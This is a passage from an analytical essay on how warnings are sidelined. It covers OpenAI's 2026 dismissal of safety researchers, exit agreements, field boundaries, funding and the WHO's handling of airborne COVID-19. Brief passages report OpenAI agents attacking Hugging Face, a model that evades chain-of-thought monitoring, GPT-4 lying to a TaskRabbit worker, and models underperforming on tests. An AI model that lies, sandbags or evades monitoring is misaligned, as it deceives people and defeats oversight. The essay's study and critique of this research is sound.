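The events of 2026 began with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI let the evaluation organisation METR investigate the attack and made Korbak METR's main technical contact. METR brought in Greenblatt to help analyse the records. According to the Journal, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would get too little access. He messaged Greenblatt through OpenAI's chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. METR published its report in late August.

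On 1 September The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was looking for the source of the leak, and its security team called in several employees, including the three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

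Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. The three also deny being the source for its article. In their letter, they give the plausible reason that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

### The accusations and the answers

All the specific accusations below come from the researchers' accounts or from news reports, because OpenAI has described the misconduct only in general terms. The last column lists records that could test each answer.

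| Researcher | Alleged misconduct | Researcher's answer | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | He sent a confidential planning document to three outsiders | He had removed sensitive details, and staff often asked outside researchers for comments | Both versions of the document, and examples of similar sharing |
| Korbak | He dealt with a third party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules | The policy in force that summer, and his messages |
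| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety groups and, by implication, leaked designs | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt, consulted his managers and removed secrets | The permission, and the text he sent |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked to lose it, and reported opening one sensitive email by mistake | Access logs, and her requests to the IT department |

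On 9 October, a day after the researchers published their letter, OpenAI replied in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said it had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter", had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and was extremely forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason only verbally and without details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for spending months warning about the loss of monitoring.

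OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold details, such as the privacy of the people involved, but the public cannot verify a breach that the company won't describe. The researchers cannot respond to the allegation if nobody has told them what the breach was. They write that they heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but that no one at OpenAI had asked them about one.

Some of the known facts favour OpenAI. Companies normally investigate the leak of a valuable design, and this inquiry began with a newspaper article, not a complaint about the three researchers. OpenAI had also tolerated their criticism for some time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had written publicly that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone.

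Other facts favour the researchers. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR and, according to Balesni, had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, so contact with outsiders cannot have been an offence by itself. A spokeswoman for OpenAI said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email in itself. Her answers narrow the accusations but leave it unclear which ones remain.

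### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former employees from describing how the company treated its critics. That month Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and never to reveal that they had made the promise. People who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

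Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, had resigned in April because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him equity worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

The day after Piper's article appeared, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that contained the relevant powers and bore his signature. The signature shows that the provision was not the work of junior staff alone, but it does not prove that he knew about it, because chief executives sometimes sign documents they have not read closely. The following week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their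 vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise.

The exit agreements are the best-documented part of the 2024 episode because reporters obtained them. OpenAI used them to put the same pressure on everyone who left, not to punish a particular warning, so nobody can know how many warnings they prevented.

More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked for better protection for employees who raise concerns (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about the agreements, and two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, asked Altman how OpenAI protected such employees. The researchers dismissed in 2026 were able to criticise the company publicly within about a week.

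### Colleagues, legislators and prosecutors

Most of the colleagues who reacted in October 2026 had already left OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes Pamela Mishkin, a former employee, who called the dismissals a clear effort to undermine the outside evaluators that AI companies had promised to admit. Girish Sastry, another former employee, wrote that OpenAI had often given vague explanations and waited for people to forget. Both judged the company by its record and did not claim to know what the investigation had found.

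According to Mowshowitz, current employees made no comment. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Fear would explain the employees' silence, but so would uncertainty about the facts or a belief that OpenAI was right. An anonymous staff survey could help distinguish these explanations.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and requested answers by 13 November. Such a letter can embarrass a company but, unlike a subpoena, cannot compel it to answer.

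California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. The lawsuit concerns how OpenAI tested its models, but it could reveal internal records of how managers responded to safety concerns. No lawsuit or formal complaint by the three researchers appears to have become public by late November.

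OpenAI did not withdraw from METR, though the researchers had feared it would use their dismissal as a pretext to do so. On the day California sued, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards. Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors would stay for limited periods, could not use the company's internal chat and could speak only to certain staff. OpenAI itself said that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

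All three researchers criticised the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni said that during his last week at the company he had heard evaluators haggling over small improvements in access. The restrictions therefore began before the dismissals and can't simply be a consequence of them.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, left in late September, and his departure became public in early October. According to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*, he had helped write the model safety reports the company publishes with its releases. Just before leaving, he wrote on social media that OpenAI was changing significantly every day, but he did not know whether it was changing fast enough.

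In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that he could have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that he found his team too busy with current models for deeper reforms, and that he concluded companies also needed outside pressure. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* quotes his view that before developers build much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that AI makes safe decisions. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its safeguards and could stop training or delay a release when necessary.

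Robinson left OpenAI by choice, as Coxon had left Anthropic, so his departure raises no question of punishment by his employer. His essay is useful evidence about working conditions at OpenAI because he had helped oversee its Preparedness Framework, but it cannot show why the company dismissed his colleagues.

### Why these cases are hard to judge

Companies often punish researchers for the same disclosures that warn outsiders about a risk. A researcher can't tell an outsider that a new design will make models harder to monitor without revealing something about the design. Aschenbrenner showed his planning document to outsiders because he wanted their advice on safety. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer sincerely objects to the disclosure while accepting the concern behind it, or objects to the concern and is using the disclosure as an excuse.

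Disappearing messages add to the problem because neither an investigator nor the employee can show that the deleted messages were harmless. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", and people who handle valuable secrets do have reason not to leave old conversations on a phone.

Both explanations could also be true. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI found what it considered a breach but would only have warned him had he not sent the memo to the board. Proof of a breach would therefore not rule out the memo as a reason for his dismissal.

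OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty by giving its records to an independent investigator. Evidence of ordinary discipline would include a clear written rule that predated the conduct and similar penalties for other employees who broke it. For 2026, the obvious comparison is with the other people the security team interviewed, especially any who had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs. For 2024, Izmailov would be a good comparison if he had shared similar material without writing to the board, but neither he nor OpenAI appears to have publicly described what he did.

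Evidence of retaliation would include a message giving the warnings as a reason for dismissal, a rule that managers enforced only against critics, or a decision to dismiss someone before the investigation had found anything. Aschenbrenner says he was explicitly given such a reason, which would be strong evidence if a witness or a written record confirmed it. The three researchers have reported nothing as direct. Their case rests mainly on timing, their prominence as critics and OpenAI's failure to explain itself. These justify an inquiry but don't establish a motive.

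### A conflict over secrecy and schedule

Unlike Gebru, Weizenbaum, and Cremer and Kemp, the OpenAI researchers mostly did not challenge what their community regarded as important. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework required stronger protection against theft for its more dangerous models. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination to keep advanced AI aligned. In its statement about the dismissals, OpenAI agreed with the three that preserving the ability to monitor models required a commitment from the whole industry.

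According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the *New York Times*, two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. In this account, they gave a reason for accepting the risk but did not dispute that it existed.

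The same problem arose again in November, when OpenAI published a safety report with GPT-6.2 Astra. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the model was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The dismissed researchers had asked companies not to pursue developments that made models harder to monitor. OpenAI, which had accepted the general principle, disclosed the result and released the model.

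Aschenbrenner's warning and the 2026 warning are also in tension. He wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets more closely, and in 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that it had restricted how many employees could see its most sensitive algorithms. The researchers dismissed in 2026 needed to discuss some of those secrets with outsiders. Giving trusted evaluators full access could serve both aims, but companies are reluctant to do so. Even Anthropic's agreement with METR, which the Journal describes as giving "employee-like access", excludes model architectures because of the risk of leaks, although a model's architecture helps determine how much of its reasoning people can read.

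## How warnings are sidelined: the mechanisms compared

OpenAI fired researchers whose warnings it largely accepted. The alignment researchers who passed over "Gradual Disempowerment" mostly had no power over its authors and carried on with other work. A warning can lose influence without anyone opposing it.

The table compares the six cases by mechanism. "Documented" means published texts, records or undisputed reports show the mechanism operating. "Claimed" means the evidence is one side's account or an inference. A dash means there is no good evidence of the mechanism.

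| Mechanism | Takeover warnings | "Stochastic Parrots" | "Democratising Risk" | Gradual disempowerment | Attachment to chatbots | OpenAI dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the field's boundary | Documented | Documented | Claimed | Documented | Documented | — |
| Higher burden of proof | — | Claimed | Claimed | — | Documented | — |
| Metrics that miss the harm | — | — | Claimed | Claimed | Documented | — |
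| Dependence on few funders | — | — | Claimed | — | — | — |
| Company review of publications | — | Documented | — | — | — | — |
| Closed networks | — | Documented | Claimed | Claimed | — | — |
| Discounting the speaker | Documented | Claimed | Claimed | Documented | Documented | Claimed |
| Dismissal or threat of a penalty | — | Dismissals documented, motive disputed | Claimed | — | Dismissal documented, motive disputed | Threat documented, motive for dismissals disputed |

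Field boundaries appear in five of the six cases and dependence on funders in only one. This difference may partly reflect what outsiders can see, since researchers say in public what they think their field is about, while funders reject applications in private.

### Drawing the field's boundary

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, described how scientists win authority and money through what he called boundary-work, in which they credit science with selected characteristics that exclude a rival activity. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, stressed that science was empirical and useful when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and pure when he compared it with engineering.

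Boundary-work can also push out people who claim to be scientists. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe and other phrenologists said they could judge character from bumps on the skull. Some critics answered with evidence. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum, a part of the brain, was larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. But opponents also argued that phrenology served religious and political ends. Combe failed to get a chair at the university, and phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the Edinburgh School of Arts. Researchers later took some phrenological ideas into physiological psychology without accepting Combe as a scientist. Phrenology was mostly wrong, so being excluded from a field does not show that a claim is right.

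Gieryn expected scientists to use the same style of argument to separate specialities within science, though his examples did not test this. Several of the AI cases fit his expectation. The 2009 AAAI panel traced fears of superintelligence largely to novels, films and futurists, which placed those fears outside serious research. David Krueger, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Hinton ranked Gebru's concerns below his own by using "existential" in a sense that excluded them.

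These examples show that people drew boundaries, but not that a warning lost support as a result. OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its Preparedness Framework had a more concrete effect, because the framework determines which dangers the company must assess before a release. But the change probably did not cause the sycophancy failure that soon followed.

Gieryn did not accuse the scientists he studied of bad faith. Science is both pure and useful, and Tyndall described it in whichever way helped his case. Someone who says biased hiring software is not a safety problem may likewise sincerely believe it and also benefit, for instance because a narrower definition of safety keeps grants for their own speciality.

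### Closed networks

Researchers hear about many ideas from people they already work with, so a warning from outside their circle may never reach them. The most detailed evidence about such circles in AI comes from "Mind the Gap!", in which Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom.

The researchers searched papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. Many of the matches were irrelevant, so they used a language model to screen titles and abstracts, which cut 11,831 candidates to 6,442. They checked a sample of its decisions by hand and agreed with almost all. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched keywords from only one list, and as mixed otherwise. They classed authors the same way, based on all their papers, and drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

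In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. This figure overstates the separation because it partly follows from how authors were labelled. A pure safety author has, by definition, written only pure safety papers, so any co-author also has a safety paper and cannot be labelled a pure ethics author. Every collaboration between the two fields must therefore involve a mixed author. Mixed authors made up 51 per cent of the network, but many of them may not have worked seriously on both subjects, because one keyword from the other field was enough for the label.

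Roytburg and Miller also report that 5 per cent of papers carried more than 85 per cent of the links between the communities. Similarly, the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors joining safety to ethics. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, however, the figure for authors was still 86.4 per cent. Most of the concentration among authors therefore arises because a few people write with many others, which would be true without any divide between the fields.

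The study's evidence on distance is more informative. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random. But they connected only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics authors. The two communities are somewhat separate, and ethics researchers are also rather scattered among themselves.

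Co-authorship data cannot show hostility or suppression. Two researchers who refuse to speak to each other look the same in these data as two who have never met, or two who read each other's work with interest but have no project in common. The network also does not show what happened to any particular warning.

Interviews give a better idea of how a closed network works. Transformer, a publication about AI, described a safety community in which colleagues, friends and partners often live and work in the same few places. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently hired for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. Joining the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the field's research appears, requires earning the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. When Krueger asked safety researchers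 outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine-learning venues, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

These habits save time, which matters to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years. They also mean a newcomer with an unusual concern needs an introduction before anyone considers the argument. The interviews explain how a good warning could fail for lack of contacts, but they don't include an example.

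Insularity can also affect how a community judges the evidence for its own dominant threat model. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with people's. Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her admirers took such combinations as evidence of language without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later studied videos of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously been prompting his signs.

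Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in some studies of scheming. In a well-known story from the testing of GPT-4, the model lied to a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get them to solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In another study, models underperformed on a test after researchers told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed had yet been formally peer reviewed.

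Critics of research on AI scheming pointed out that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the papers, and that these authors belonged to a close community that expected human-level AI soon. The critics thought this created a constant risk of groupthink. They did not count the authors or test whether outsiders would read the same results differently, so groupthink remains a plausible suspicion. They wanted better experiments because they took the danger of scheming seriously.

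Some of their objections apply less to the events of 2026. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim was a real company, not part of a story researchers had written to tempt a model. Researchers can still disagree about what the agents were trying to achieve.

### Burdens of proof and unsuitable metrics

Asking for more evidence when a claim is surprising is often sensible, but it becomes sidelining when two claims have similar support and only the unwelcome one has to meet the higher standard. The best evidence of this comes from outside AI. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a paper that described the same methods but different results. Reviewers tended to judge the paper much more harshly when the results contradicted their theoretical views.

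Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with papers on AI risk, and the evidence from the six cases is weaker. Google's complaints about "Stochastic Parrots" included its literature review, but one Google researcher said that reviewers had never checked the literature reviews in his papers. Cremer and Kemp said that their field had accepted differential technological development with almost no peer-reviewed support. Summerfield and colleagues' findings make that complaint more believable, because they suggest that claims matching a community's fears can spread on thin evidence. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that it was much easier at the company to make claims about how good AI would be than to discuss its downsides.

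"Gradual Disempowerment" was not clearly held to a double standard, since one critic says that researchers who warned about failed alignment once had to meet the same demand for a detailed story.

A related problem arises when an organisation bases its decisions on metrics, none of which measures the harm. The clearest example is OpenAI's release of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite some testers' unease.

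An average rating can hide a serious harm even when it measures people's reactions correctly. Suppose 1,000 people try a new version of a chatbot and rate it out of 10. For 997 of them, it is slightly more pleasant than the old one and their ratings rise by 0.1. The other three suffer so badly that their ratings fall from 10 to 0. The average changes by

(997 × 0.1 − 3 × 10) / 1,000 ≈ +0.07.

The new version wins the test. Among 800 million users, the same proportion would be 2.4 million people.

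Better measurement does not guarantee that a company will act on the results. OpenAI had already measured GPT-6.2 Astra's improved ability to evade monitoring when it released the model, so the decision to release it depended on how much weight managers gave that result.

### Funders and company reviewers

A researcher with an unusual idea needs only one funder to say yes, so the number of independent funders matters. Suppose that each has a 20 per cent chance of supporting a project. With a single funder, the project's chance is 20 per cent. With five who decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is

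1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent.

If all five rely on the same advisers, they will tend to make the same decision, and the chance falls back towards 20 per cent. A field can therefore have plenty of money and still offer few real opportunities to someone who disagrees with those advisers.

AI safety has depended heavily on donors connected with effective altruism. Between January 2024 and late 2025, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI, according to *Transformer*. Donors from the same circle also paid for much of the training of new alignment researchers. *Transformer* gives no total for the whole field, so we can't calculate what share of all funding the $205 million represents.

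Coefficient Giving is also *Transformer*'s main funder, which the article discloses. This gave the publication a reason to avoid criticising the foundation. The article nevertheless argues that such close ties allow a few ideas to dominate the field, so at least one grantee felt able to criticise the arrangement, though this one case can't show how many others stayed silent.

It is harder to show that funders' preferences changed what researchers studied. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, "misguided". He attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Hendrycks is a critic, and researchers may also have liked the subject or found it promising. The claim that reviewers tried to stop "Democratising Risk" for fear of offending donors rests on Cremer's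 account, and several grantmakers said they would not penalise such criticism. A stronger test would compare the grants critics later received with those received by researchers of similar ability who had not criticised the donors.

The warning about AI takeover benefited from having a few rich supporters. Academic funders had shown little interest in alignment, but Musk and Open Philanthropy could fund the work without convincing them. When a field depends on a few funders, a neglected warning can therefore gain support if one of them happens to believe it, but whoever raises the next one has to convince the same donors.

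Companies have more direct control over their employees' research, since they can block a paper as well as decline to pay for it. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to *Transformer* as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look rather than whether it was sound. He said this influenced which projects people took on, because nobody wants to spend months on work the company may not let them publish.

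If he is right, the list of papers a company has blocked understates the effect of its review, because some researchers never start the work. One anonymous account is weak evidence for how OpenAI operates. The evidence about Google is much stronger, since Reuters and Carlini identified specific edits to several papers. Companies also have good reasons for review, including protecting users' data and trade secrets. To judge a requested change, it helps to ask whether reviewers would have requested it in a paper that praised the product.

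### Discounting the speaker

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a listener to find a speaker less credible than the speaker deserves. Her main examples involve prejudice about identity, such as race or sex. She does not count innocent mistakes about someone's reliability.

Gebru's claim that Google treated her work differently because of who she was would fit Fricker's definition if true. Most of the other examples fit it less well. McCarthy brought up Weizenbaum's supposed debt to the political left, which was irrelevant to the argument but had nothing to do with race or sex. The reader who didn't trust Kulveit and his co-authors enough to finish their paper was mainly saving time. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told *Transformer* that academics used to be as suspicious of alignment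 researchers as they might be of someone recruiting for a religion. In each example, a judgement about the speaker, whether or not it was unjust, partly replaced an assessment of the argument.

There is large-scale evidence that academics undervalue new ideas from under-represented groups. *Why so Few, Still?* describes a 2020 study in which Bas Hofstra and colleagues analysed over a million US doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015. They used software to identify topics that a thesis had connected for the first time, then checked how often later work made the same connection. Women and people of colour introduced more new connections, but other researchers adopted them less often. Women also had about 5 per cent lower odds of becoming faculty, and under-represented minorities about 25 per cent lower odds. These gaps were wider among those whose work had more impact.

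Prejudice may not be the whole explanation. Hofstra said in the Eos article *Deep biases prevent diverse talent from advancing* that under-represented scholars tended to combine more distant ideas, which partly explained why their work received less credit. Specialists may find such work harder to recognise or use. The study could not assign theses to authors at random, so differences in supervisors, contacts or money may also have contributed.

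Hofstra and colleagues studied demographic minorities, not people with minority opinions, and most theses do not contain warnings. Their results make it more plausible that an organisation would undervalue a warning from a black woman such as Gebru, but they are not evidence about what Google's managers thought. Judging that would require knowing how the managers treated a similar paper by someone else.

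### Dismissal and the fear of it

In *Dissent in science*, Martin (2014) defines suppression of dissent as unfair treatment of a scientist because of their research, teaching or public statements. The methods include censorship, refusal of grants and dismissal. Employers use some of the same methods against people who do their jobs badly, so Martin suggests checking whether the trouble began soon after the scientist spoke out, whether the employer treats comparable colleagues more leniently, and whether other dissenters in the same field have had similar experiences.

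The timing of several dismissals fits his description. Google dismissed Gebru within days of her protest over the paper, and OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang after they had warned for months about the loss of monitoring. But timing is weak evidence in an organisation with many critics. According to the three researchers, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition on slowing AI development. If OpenAI dismissed 1 per cent of its staff each year for reasons unrelated to their opinions, about four of those signatories would lose their jobs annually. Unrelated dismissals at that rate would not explain why three prominent critics were dismissed at the same moment, though a single leak investigation might.

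Comparing critics who lost their jobs with their colleagues would be more informative, but neither Google nor OpenAI has published the records this requires. It is also difficult to establish a pattern from a handful of famous cases, because reporters write about critics who lose their jobs but seldom about critics who keep them, or about employees with no public opinions who are dismissed for a similar breach.

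Martin also distinguishes the harm to the dismissed scientist from the effect on colleagues who see it happen. They may avoid a controversial subject or keep quiet about what they know, and he thinks this self-censorship may do more damage because it is more widespread and harder to notice. OpenAI's old exit agreements could have caused self-censorship even if the company never cancelled anyone's equity. The anonymous forum commenter who expected open disagreement to ruin their chances of a grant described the same pressure to keep quiet, whether or not any funder would have penalised them.

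Martin's signs concern fairness and cannot show whether a dissenter is correct. He applies them to critics of fluoridation as well as of pesticides and nuclear power. Medical professionals have criticised him for giving too much credence to discredited claims about vaccines, which he disputes.

### Intent and ordinary incentives

Retaliation requires intent, because it means punishing someone for raising a concern. Company review requires someone to change or stop a paper, but not necessarily to hide a danger. A lawyer who replaces "dangers" with "risks" may only be trying to avoid a lawsuit. Discounting a speaker can be deliberate, as when someone attacks a critic's motives to avoid the argument, or it can come from a prejudice the listener would sincerely deny.

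The remaining mechanisms can operate without anyone wanting to silence a warning. Researchers define their field around the work they know, and reviewers find familiar claims easier to believe. Managers use the data they have. Donors and employers save time by relying on recommendations from people they trust. Each decision may be reasonable, yet together they can leave nobody responsible for a danger that falls between fields. People can also exploit these mechanisms, for instance by choosing a metric because it will make a product look safe. Showing that would take evidence of why they chose the metric, since the result looks the same either way.

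The six cases differ mainly in who held power over the person giving the warning. Google and OpenAI could fire a researcher and control access to information. Existential-risk researchers could at most withhold jobs, grants and goodwill from Cremer and Kemp, who published anyway. Weizenbaum kept his post at MIT, and critics of "Gradual Disempowerment" had little leverage over the researchers who wrote it.

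The warnings also differed in how close they were to the community's existing beliefs. Kulveit and his co-authors already belonged to the AI safety community, and their argument reached a major conference and researchers at several companies within a year. Their contacts probably helped, even though Kulveit thought the same community was avoiding the subject. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 were even closer to their employer's stated position. Their dispute was about disclosure and speed, so a broader definition of safety or a new metric would not have resolved it.

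Inaction can sideline a warning more effectively than deliberate suppression. Martin notes that suppression sometimes backfires by bringing the dissenter more attention, as Google's order to withdraw "Stochastic Parrots" did within weeks. Nobody tried to suppress Weizenbaum's observation that people confided in ELIZA, but researchers took decades to run controlled trials of how such conversations affect people.

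## When a community is right to set a warning aside

People remember Weizenbaum's remarks about ELIZA because chatbots later made them important. Many other warnings never came true, and few historians write about those. A list of famous ignored warnings therefore makes research communities look worse at judging dissenters than they are.

Some invented figures show how much the historical record could understate a field's ability to judge warnings. Suppose a field receives 1,000 warnings, of which 20 are right. Its members take up 60, including 10 of the right ones, and set aside the other 940. About 17 per cent of the warnings they took up were right, compared with 1 per cent of those they set aside, so they chose fairly well. Historians will still be able to write about the ten correct warnings that were set aside, and will have little reason to mention the 930 wrong ones.

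Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, compare the treatment of scientists who said that COVID-19 was airborne with two famous cases. John Snow argued in the 1850s that water spread cholera, and Ignaz Semmelweis showed in 1847 that handwashing prevented deaths in a maternity clinic. Both died before the medical establishment accepted their conclusions. But Snow was arguing against an orthodoxy that wrongly blamed cholera on foul air, whereas in 2020 it was a minority who correctly warned that a disease was airborne. The unpopularity of a claim is therefore weak evidence about whether it is true.

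A warning can also look like a false alarm in hindsight because people heeded it and prevented the harm. A fair judgement of a community depends on what its members could have known when they decided, and that is easier to see where the facts are now fairly clear.

### The scientists who said COVID-19 was airborne

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne and called claims to the contrary misinformation. It had a practical reason to worry about such claims. According to *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, protective equipment was scarce worldwide, yet some public health officials were wearing hazmat suits to inspect outbreaks.

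Four days later, the physicist Lidia Morawska sent the WHO a petition from 36 experts who thought people were catching the virus by inhaling it. *Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Airborne Transmission*, by Morawska, Bahnfleth and colleagues, gives the petitioners' side of what followed. Someone from the WHO phoned within an hour, and the group held a conference call with WHO staff and outside experts on 3 April. The petitioners thought the WHO's side was trying to undermine them. On 16 April the WHO replied in writing that airborne spread was mainly limited to medical procedures that create aerosols, such as intubation.

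The group then wrote an open letter, which two journals rejected. One reviewer objected that cases were falling in countries that had taken no measures against airborne spread. The argument was weak because keeping people apart also makes them less likely to inhale each other's breath. A third journal published the letter on 6 July as *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (Morawska and Milton, 2020), with the support of 239 scientists. They came from 32 countries, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, a study of Canadian news coverage.

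The dispute was partly about the size of the particles people breathe out. Health agencies called particles larger than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) droplets and assumed they fell to the ground within one or two metres. They called smaller ones aerosols, which could float. *How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021) traced the 5-micrometre limit through decades of citations, many of which led back to William Wells, an American researcher who studied airborne infection in the 1930s. But Wells had put the boundary at about 100 micrometres. Droplets larger than that reach the ground before they evaporate, while smaller ones dry out first and can stay in the air.

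The 5-micrometre figure probably came from research on which particles are small enough to reach the deepest parts of the lungs. That matters for tuberculosis, but the COVID-19 virus can also infect the nose and throat. Randall and colleagues think later writers confused this limit with the size limit for particles that stay airborne, though they found no text that explicitly made the connection. In still air, a 5-micrometre particle takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres. Morawska and Milton calculated that ordinary indoor air currents would carry it tens of metres in that time.

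They also cited an outbreak in a Chinese restaurant, where video showed no contact between the infected diner and the people at other tables who caught the virus. They admitted that the evidence for airborne spread was incomplete, but pointed out that it was similarly incomplete for large droplets and contaminated surfaces, the routes on which the WHO was already basing its advice. In the letter, they asked for better ventilation, air filters, germicidal ultraviolet lights and less crowding indoors. Many of these measures were cheap, and some required only opening doors and windows.

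The day after the letter appeared, the WHO acknowledged that evidence of airborne spread was emerging, but it changed its advice slowly. Jimenez and colleagues, several of whom had signed the letter, report that the WHO promoted ventilation in November 2020, accepted in April 2021 that aerosols were important, and clearly described both short-range and long-range airborne transmission on one of its web pages that December. They think earlier acceptance would have led to better masks, more outdoor activity, and less spending on disinfecting surfaces. Morawska and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say how many lives this would have saved.

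In 2024 the WHO and four public health agencies agreed on new terms, published in the WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens*. The report drops the size limit and calls particles of any size "infectious respiratory particles". People can inhale them at short or long range, which the report calls airborne transmission, or the particles can land directly on the eyes, nose or mouth. Both routes count as transmission "through the air". By adopting these terms, the agencies conceded the petitioners' main scientific point, but the WHO's guidance on preventing infection did not change. The participants still disagreed about the consequences, because requiring respirators and special hospital rooms for every disease that people can inhale would be very expensive, especially for poor countries.

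The WHO met the petitioners within days and answered them in writing, and its concern about scarce respirators was legitimate. But the shortage justified reserving respirators for the people who needed them most, not telling the public that the virus was not airborne or delaying advice about opening windows. The WHO also lacked people who could evaluate the petitioners' argument. Randall and colleagues found that its infection-control committee had several experts on handwashing and none on airborne transmission.

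### OpenAI's warning about GPT-2

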